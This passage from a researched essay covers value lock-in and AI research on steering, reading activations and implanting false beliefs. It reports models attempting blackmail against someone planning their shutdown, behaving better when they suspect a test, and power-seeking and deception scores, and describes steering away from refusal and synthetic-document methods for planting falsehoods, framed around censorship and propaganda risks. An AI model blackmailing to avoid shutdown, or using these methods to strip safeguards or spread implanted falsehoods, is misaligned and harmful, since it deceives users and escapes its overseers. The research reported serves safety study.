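| 1% | 100 years | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 0.005% |

A regime might start with a 5% risk of falling each year, four percentage points from coups and revolts and one from foreign conquest. Perfect control over the minds of its officials and subjects would reduce the yearly risk to 1%. The regime would probably still fall within a century, because this control would not reduce the risk of conquest.

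Even a regime with a 0.1% risk of ending each year is far from locked in. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

A regime's risk of falling does not stay constant, and the regime may be able to lower it. MacAskill suggests that a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. If its risk of falling were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling. But the halving would have to continue forever, because if the risk stopped declining at any level above zero, the regime would eventually fall.

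### Lock-in without a tyrant

Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which AI learns from people who learn from AI. They suspected the loop would lead a population to converge on false beliefs and hold them with growing confidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which forms its estimate from what the people believe. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. People do not realise that the AI's answer already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then absorbs their excess confidence and returns it to everyone. The group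 is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and otherwise it finds the truth in the end. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in an error.

Even a chatbot with millions of users may not meet the condition, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The proof also does not establish how large the error would be, so a group could settle very close to the truth. The people in the model never talk to each other or realize that the AI's evidence is second-hand.

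The researchers next ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played a trusted authority that summarised their views and announced the result. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. Views on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg averaged near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the start and around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Real people might not converge in the same way, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic.

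The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The trend in the main measure bent downwards each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model, as would be expected if each new version had learned from users and was repeating their views back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety declined after the switches, with controls for other influences, but only two declines were statistically significant.

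Qiu and colleagues are not certain why variety dropped at those dates, and they call for randomised trials. Using a narrower range of concepts in messages to a chatbot is also very different from holding a false belief that no evidence can shift. The theory is still a useful addition to the argument about dictators, because it describes how a society could get stuck with values that nobody chose for it.

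### Rivals, successors and drifting values

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of the possibility of permanent lock-in. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in that argument and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Rival states could prevent a regime from becoming permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an institution could last for millions of years, but they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and arm it. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that this amounts to assuming world peace.

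MacAskill has since described less peaceful routes. If AI accelerated technological progress enough, a small lead could let one country dominate all the others. Or several powers could each lock in their own values behind defences that nobody can breach. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of such sudden leads. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he finds it easy to imagine a decentralised world of immortal competitors instead.

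Succession may matter more for what happens to a dictator's ideas than for how long he rules. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. A regime would gain more from being able to give each new leader the old leader's convictions than from a cure for ageing.

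Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but people keep altering it and it decays. These examples suggest that immortality alone would not cause lock-in. They are weaker evidence against lock-in by an institution that could restart its founders' minds and ask whether they still approved.

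Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they are less sure of this step than of the claims about storing values and preventing disruption. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilisations.

### Whether some lock-in would be good

Stability could also protect things worth keeping. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give basic human rights as an example, and suggest people might want a permanent ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation. An institution could also resist all change except through processes its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

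Making today's values permanent is dangerous because they may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to share its values could end that progress, even with good intentions.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed that humanity spend centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He recognised the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to protect such a debate, and to limit competition between nations in the meantime, might itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill feared.

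Schliesser notes that most of the lasting examples of lock-in in MacAskill's book came about through conquest, and says that lock-in is generally a project for "team evil". He would rather study the institutions that sustain many values at once. MacAskill's model of an open age is the Hundred Schools of Thought, when rival philosophies flourished in ancient China. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that no empire then existed to impose a single view. He does not think pluralism requires constant war, and mentions free speech and the division of labour as other possible sources of pluralism.

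## Experiments on reading and steering a model's internal states

Researchers can already read and change some of a language model's internal states, though only crudely. They mostly do this to try to catch deception or make the models more truthful. A regime that could similarly find and remove doubts in its officials' minds would have little to fear from them.

### How steering works

Steering is possible because a model's activations differ in a fairly consistent way between, say, flattering answers and frank ones. The simplest method has four steps:

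1. Write two sets of prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that brings out its opposite.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of this vector to its activations at the same layer.

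If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and *a* is the activation during the new prompt, then

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

*a*′ = *a* + β*v*

where β sets the strength and direction of the push.

A real activation consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two prompts that ask for flattery produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two prompts that ask for frankness produce (0, 2) and (2, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is the flattery average minus the frankness average, (3, −1).

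A new prompt then produces the activation (2, 2). Its score along the vector is (2 × 3) + (2 × −1) = 4. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5, so the activation lies slightly on the frank side. Adding the vector once moves the activation to (5, 1), which scores 14 and lies well on the flattering side. Someone who wanted the opposite result would only need to subtract the vector instead, which gives (−1, 3), with a score of −6, well on the frank side.

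Adding a steering vector and subtracting it are symmetrical operations, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not be, because the later layers are nonlinear. Only an experiment can show whether the two effects are equal.

### The 2023 result on power-seeking

*Control Symmetry* took its main example from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores how much power a model seeks and how immorally it acts. Their technique was a relative of steering. They trained a small set of extra weights to shift the activations in a chosen direction, and tried both directions on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Each score is an average over 30 games:

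| | Power, 7 billion weights | Power, 13 billion weights | Immorality, 7 billion weights | Immorality, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait raised | 108.0 | 105.5 | 110.0 | 97.6 |
| Model unaltered | 106.2 | 105.4 | 100.2 | 96.6 |
| Trait lowered | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 92.4 |

Lowering power-seeking took about six points off both models' scores. Raising it added 1.8 points to the smaller model's score and only 0.1 to the larger one's. Immorality in the smaller model was the only case in which steering in the harmful direction had the larger effect. *Control Symmetry* described the technique as working equally well in both directions, but the power-seeking figures don't support that. They are also weak evidence of a natural bias towards safety, because they come from two small models and a few dozen games.

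The same researchers got a cleaner reversal with honesty. When they added an honesty vector to a model told to lie, it gave true answers. When they subtracted the vector from a model that had been answering truthfully, it claimed that the world's highest mountain was in the United States.

### Cleaner vectors

A difference between two averages reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts. In the example above, suppose the second number represented how formal the text was, and the prompts asking for flattery were less formal. Adding (3, −1) would then make the answers more casual as well as more flattering, while adding (3, 0) would change only the flattery.

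With real activations, nobody knows in advance which numbers to discard. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, find them by comparing the target trait with many other concepts. They keep the directions in which activations vary more for the target than for the others, and drop the rest of the vector. To test the method, they deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from a single topic. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46%, compared with 12% for the filtered vector.

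They then compared their method with the plain difference of averages and with simply telling the model what to do. The results for Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, were typical:

| | Unaltered | Written instruction | Difference of averages | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
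| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Assorted topics (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Other language models scored the answers, but 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order after judging 296 of those answers on various topics.

Researchers call vectors for character traits persona vectors, after a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. Steering now has an advantage over instructions for personality and mood. A written instruction still works better for topics, so a propagandist who wanted a chatbot to keep returning to one subject could get more from a hidden system prompt, which requires no knowledge of activations.

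Steering may also last longer than prompting. Over a 20-turn conversation with another model, Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the chosen concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With the plain difference of averages, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

Breakdowns like this limit steering in general. A strong push moves activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, and the text deteriorates. This gives users some protection, because they would notice a chatbot that repeated itself, though perhaps not one that had become slightly more agreeable. Cleaner vectors weaken that protection by allowing a stronger effect before the text deteriorates.

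Xenos and colleagues call steering dual-use. They warn that better methods could make it easier to elicit deception or sycophancy from a model, although they did not test this and older methods carry the same risk. They also note that steering requires access to a model's activations, which ordinary customers lack but people who download a model with public weights have. All three models they used had public weights.

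### Refusal and "thought suppression"

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) looked for the vectors behind censorship. They use "censorship" to mean any training that keeps a model from saying what its trainer doesn't want it to say, including safety training. They argue that whether a particular restriction counts as protection or censorship depends on the observer's values.

Researchers gave eight models with public weights a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. They scored each request from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal, based on stock phrases in the model's likely replies. They then averaged the activations for refusal and for compliance, giving more weight to the clearest cases, and used the difference between the two averages as a vector. An activation's position along this vector correlated fairly well with the refusal score, so they could use the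 vector to measure censorship as well as change it.

On ordinary requests, the unaltered models refused 3% of the time or less. Steering towards refusal raised this to at least 93% in six of the models, and to 69% and 47% in the other two. On a set of harmful requests, the unaltered models refused between 66% and 97% of the time, and steering away from refusal reduced this to 16% or less. The effects in the two directions were much closer to symmetrical than in the result on power-seeking.

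A censor needs a chatbot that refuses some topics and helps with the rest, since one that refuses nearly everything would be useless. Selective refusal is harder to produce, but Xenos and colleagues cite research in which steering achieved it.

Cyberey and Evans also studied smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, which other researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable, 513 harmful prompts, and 500 harmless ones. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, skipped its written reasoning for 75% of the politically sensitive prompts, but for only 3% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It also refused 44% of the politically sensitive prompts, compared with 26% of the harmful ones.

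The model gave no reasoning for almost all of its refusals of sensitive prompts. For another third of the sensitive prompts, it skipped its reasoning but answered anyway, often in line with the government's position. Cyberey and Evans call this pattern "thought suppression". A user might find it harder to spot than a refusal, because the answer looks like any other.

To find a vector for skipping reasoning, the researchers scored each prompt by how much more likely the model was to end its reasoning immediately than to begin it. Prompts' positions along the vector correlated with this score even more closely than positions along the refusal vector had with refusals. Steering made the model skip its reasoning or carry it out, depending on the direction. When steered to reason, the model could explain why the Tiananmen Square massacre is a taboo subject in China, and mentioned government censorship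 as a reason.

In another example, the unsteered model's answer to a question about Taiwan supported China's claim to the island. With moderate steering, the answer described the issue as complicated, and with stronger steering, it described Taiwan as an independent nation. This result is harder to interpret, because the vector may have uncovered a view that training had suppressed or pushed the model towards a new one.

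Skipped reasoning is also an unreliable sign of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* examined 300 responses from a related model with 70 billion weights. Only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals, and others were brief answers to harmless questions. Forcing that model to skip its reasoning almost never made it refuse, so the skipping looks more like a by-product of training than the way the model censors.

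Cyberey and Evans expect people to use their method both to increase and to reduce a model's refusals. A company could make its chatbot refuse more requests from children and comply with more from business customers. A dissident could recover censored information, and a criminal could get help with fraudulent emails. They favour publishing such research so that companies and governments are not the only ones who have it. Publication helps a dissident who can download and run a model, but does little for a citizen who can only use a state-approved chatbot.

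### Four ways to read activations

Anthropic uses one test to see whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model acts as an assistant and reads emails which reveal that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. A model that suspects the story is invented may behave well only for that reason, so researchers would like to detect the suspicion even if the model never mentions it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describe attempts to do this. The table shows example outputs from four kinds of tool. The first two are illustrations, and the last two come from real tests on Claude models.

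| Tool | What the researcher supplies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | a property, with labelled examples | a high score for "this is a test" |
| Activation oracle | a question, such as whether the model thinks this is a test | "Yes", perhaps with an explanation |
| Natural language autoencoder | nothing beyond the activation | short paragraphs, one of which mentions "a constructed scenario" |
| Jacobian lens | nothing beyond the activation | a ranked list of words, including *fake* and *fictional* |

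**Probes** need the fewest resources of the four methods. The scores in the flattery example form a simple probe, with 5 as the dividing line. Zou and colleagues built a similar one for honesty by prompting a model either to be honest or to lie. It distinguished the two in more than 90% of new examples, and it also responded to unprompted lies and to falsehoods the model had made up.

The indicator for lying also responded when the model was only considering what would happen if it lied. The indicator for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. A loyalty test built this way might flag an official for any thought about disloyalty, even about how to prevent it.

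A probe can also detect information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction that represents how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, gave the most accurate readings, but steering along its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of averages worked well for both reading and steering.

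**Activation oracles** are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) trained them on a wide range of questions, then tested them on models whose further training was new to the oracles. To succeed, an oracle had to describe something that was in the activations but not in the text.

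An activation oracle's answer can be misleading even when it is correct. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could, without detecting anything hidden. The paper also lists vague answers and hallucinations among current problems.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on one narrow dataset, so better ones may make fewer mistakes. But they suspect that the question itself gives an oracle material for a false answer, as a leading question can for a human witness.

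**Natural language autoencoders** do without questions. Each one starts as two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all activations, the measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

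Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, on a scale where guessing the average every time would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true, so the researchers also tested whether the descriptions predicted behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, the description indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were garbled.

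No one can directly verify whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic tended to lower the rate. The percentages mean little, because the researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any one of them suggested suspicion. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it.

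The descriptions often contain invented details. For example, an autoencoder described a text about Korean royal history as citing a particular chronicle that the text did not cite. General themes were right more often than specifics. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true, but further training did not reduce the share of false claims.

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text, but not its claims about the model's reasoning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore does not call even a wildly implausible description false.

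The descriptions can also reveal information about users. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that it had inferred from slight cues that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to find faulty training data. In other tests, the descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the text implied it. A company could collect such inferences about its customers even if its chatbot never mentioned them, though it could get much of the same information more cheaply by asking a language model to read the conversation.

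The computation required limits that kind of surveillance in any case. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to describe a single activation, so covering a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Anyone monitoring millions of conversations would be more likely to use probes.

**The Jacobian lens** lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in the activation *h* would change the activations at the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

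*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

The ranked list comes from multiplying an activation by *J* and then converting the result to words the way the model normally does at its last layer.

They tested the lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model answered. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens could also detect a thought unrelated to the text. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens's top word was "orange".

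In the blackmail test, the researchers removed the directions for words such as *fake* and *fictional*. The share of runs in which the model openly identified the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Its suspicion had therefore been one reason for its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Safety testers can use this procedure to see how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, but the same procedure would let an interrogator stop a mind from noticing that it was being deceived.

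Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to shape a model's reasoning without training it on the behaviour they wanted. They paused Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. In later tests, where they never asked it to reflect, its average dishonesty score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in one test, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 in another. More terms related to ethics appeared in the lens, and removing their directions brought the dishonesty score back up to 0.22. The principles came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The procedure doesn't require good principles, though others might not take hold as easily.

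The lens can name only concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single token, and it does not show how those concepts relate. For example, a list containing *threat* and *shutdown* does not show who is threatening whom. Some of the lists it produces make no sense. The model can also do routine processing without the representations the lens detects, so Gurnee and colleagues caution that the lens might miss a well-practised form of bad behaviour.

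### Whether the tools would work on brains

Of these tools, the probe has the closest equivalent in neuroscience, since brain decoding already relies on software trained on labelled recordings.

The other methods depend on things that researchers can do with a neural network but not with a brain. The Jacobian lens works because software can calculate exactly how a small change in a network's middle layers would affect its final layer. An autoencoder starts from two copies of the model it is meant to describe. Steering adjusts thousands of chosen values at once, whereas a magnetic pulse from outside the skull affects a whole patch of tissue.

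The tools also have to be tailored to each mind. Xenos and colleagues had to compute separate vectors for each of their three models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders seemed to work well across versions of the same model, but two people's brains are probably more like two separately trained models. Each person might therefore have to supply their own training data, and could refuse.

Gurnee and colleagues see a resemblance between what their lens detects and the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and a thought becomes conscious when the workspace makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the theory, discuss several close similarities.

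The brain's workspace depends on activity that loops back and forth between regions, while a language model passes information forward through its layers once for each token. Even if the two matched perfectly, neuroscientists would learn only what kind of signal to look for, and they would still have to record it through a skull or with implanted electrodes.

The training method behind activation oracles might transfer more easily. A language model could in principle learn to answer questions about brain recordings if it were trained on enough recordings whose content was already known. The main obstacle would be collecting them, because people would have to spend a long time in a scanner or accept surgery.

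## Experiments on implanting beliefs in a model

Steering changes a model only while someone keeps adding the steering vector, but training can permanently change what the model treats as true. Safety researchers sometimes want to make such a change even when the new belief is false. They say a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true, and leave open whether it has beliefs in the way people do.

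### Why safety researchers implant falsehoods

Researchers want to implant beliefs partly so that they can convince a model that a test scenario is real and keep suspicion from affecting its behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* lists this use alongside building "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Auditors can practise on a model organism because the people who built it know what flaw there is to find.

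*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a similar way to test lie detectors. A model could learn to believe something false and then to lie about it. Its statements would be true, so it would look like an ordinary model, but a good detector should still flag them as lies.

Researchers have also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A clever prompt may get a model to explain how to make a poison despite its training to refuse, but a model that believes a faulty recipe can reveal only that recipe. A censor would also value this method, because post-training alone can leave forbidden facts in the weights.

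### Documents from an invented world

In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used software that finds and overwrites the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example to change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

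The remaining method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model on generated documents that all assume the claim is true. It has four steps:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and think of specific documents of each type.
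3. Have it write the documents, then criticise and revise them.
4. Train the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, in much the same way as it learned from text in pre-training.

One of the false claims was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The fictional details in its universe context include a researcher called Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that used her discovery to improve its predictions. When the researchers later asked the trained model to repair a trading program, it based the new design on Marconi's work.

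The ordinary web pages in the training data keep the model from bringing up the implanted claim too often. Without them, a model that had learned a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease mentioned the drug in answers to loosely related questions. The researchers also put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document, which taught the model to mention the claim unprompted mainly after that marker.

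SDF is cheap. A set of 40,000 documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, contains about 20 million tokens. Generating it cost about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, not counting training. Belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Implanting beliefs doesn't require access to a model's weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose weights are not public, by training them on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Belief was strongest in the largest of these models.

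The documents had to be consistent with one another and state the claim clearly. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but were much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. The apparent authority of the sources made little difference, and belief was just as strong when the documents cited invented institutions or none at all.

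The researchers put a notice on every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked, but still absorbed their content. Implanting the belief failed for every claim only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which its instructions were to pretend that the claim was true.

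### One false claim, three tests

Belief depth is how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. The researchers asked for software to run a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In the example in *Believe It or Not*, the SDF model based its estimate on cakes baking at 450°F.

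**Robustness** is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

**Internal representation** refers to whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements. The researchers trained a truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the false statement (450°F) and the true one (350°F). The implanted belief passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

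They also devised a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then trained the probe to tell truth from falsehood on these topics and 20 others, always leaving out the topic they would test it on. If this probe classified a false claim as true, they could find no general "truth direction" that separated the claim from real knowledge.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. For SDF they were roughly as follows:

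| Kind of claim | Example | Used in related tasks | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs before they took effect | usually | held | missed every false claim |
| Event covered by the training data | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | usually | held | missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually | mostly held | caught them |
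| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | less often | some gave way | caught them |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because even the untrained model tended to favour the false versions, as the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising.

Prompting worked about as well as SDF in related tasks, but prompted models dropped the implanted claim when challenged. A model prompted to believe the Kansas claim repeated it at first, then gave the correct result, a 59% vote against the amendment, as soon as the researchers asked it to look for errors. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

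Models that were only prompted also passed the ordinary truth probe, so passing it is weak evidence of belief. The scrutiny tests are more informative. An unaltered model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but badly when the researchers asked it to examine its reasoning. SDF models mostly did not show this drop, which suggests that they were doing something other than pretending.

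Models trained on the egregious claims behaved more strangely. One trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

### Argument and longer reasoning

The debate about Kansas shows how a model can defend an implanted belief. The SDF model maintained that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When its opponent found the story implausible, the model said that high turnout in conservative rural counties had outweighed the suburbs, and it named Camden County, which does not exist in Kansas, as one of the suburban areas. The opponent attacked the story's logic but did not cite the real result, so a well-informed user could challenge the model more strongly.

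Longer reasoning did not weaken the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and asked it to think critically about them. They varied the number of reasoning steps from none to 30, and in another version told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day. Belief in the claims stayed about the same up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. It switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. When considering the implanted claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

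This may be because developers train models to reason by rewarding them for solving problems, and questioning their own settled beliefs seldom helps models do that. A future model with more practice at self-criticism might do better.

### A belief for every prompt

SDF needs a new training run whenever the false belief changes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any claim they placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

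Researchers generated about 10,000 false claims and wrote synthetic documents for each one. During training, each document followed a tag containing its claim, so the model learned that text after the tag is written as if the claim were true. The researchers then filled the tag with claims that were not in the training data and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. The original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard on simple questions at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

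Those beliefs were shallower than the ones ordinary SDF produces. When Sutradhar and Roger told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false claim, it kept to the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models that had gone through ordinary SDF for a single claim did so more often.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim and never cited the tag. The share of conversations in which the belief survived rose to 55%. They caution against taking such gains at face value, because they had trained the model on the same measure they used to test its belief. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more firmly.

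They therefore also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as *false* and *mistaken* in the activations. The lens found many such words when the original model read a false claim in the tag, but almost none in the trained models. This supports the idea that the trained models were not privately rejecting the claims. But before the reinforcement learning, the lens readings did not predict which claims the models would maintain when challenged.

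A larger model, with 27 billion weights, gave a less encouraging result. It acted on the claims in about 90% of cases, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%. Most of what looked like belief was the model following its instructions. If this pattern continues in still larger models, the method may more easily get them to follow instructions than to believe the claims.

Its value for safety testing is also unproven. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to tell the 27-billion-weight model that the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with this claim and 13 of 120 without it, a difference too small to show an effect. The model seldom suspected it was being tested even without the claim, so the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit.

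The two researchers describe the method as a research tool, not something for deployed models. But a company or government could use a working version to change a chatbot's beliefs as easily as it rewrites a system prompt. It could change the official account of an event overnight, and the chatbot would present the new version as if it had always been part of its training.

### A sincere official history

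An implanted belief is harder to notice than a refusal, since the model answers readily and can supply evidence for the belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs in English and found them equally strong when they asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so switching languages would not avoid them. A jailbreak would not help either if the model no longer treats the true account as true.

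It is harder to tell whether such a model sincerely believes the implanted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether SDF has worked raises the same problems as checking any other belief of a model. The model may be playing a role, or may believe the claim in one context and not in another. This hardly matters to a propagandist, provided the model acts as if it believes the claim in the contexts where people use it.

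The main obstacle is that implanted beliefs in egregious falsehoods remain brittle. Training a chatbot to say that nothing happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would have to counteract a large body of contrary text. The closest claim in the experiments, that Western intelligence agencies had invented the Berlin Wall, was classed as egregious. A regime might have more success implanting a lower death toll or the claim that the protesters attacked first.

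Much propaganda consists of plausible falsehoods. The false Kansas election result, for example, has the wrong winner and an invented margin, and the model still believed it after debate. A government that had stolen an election would want a chatbot to report this kind of result.

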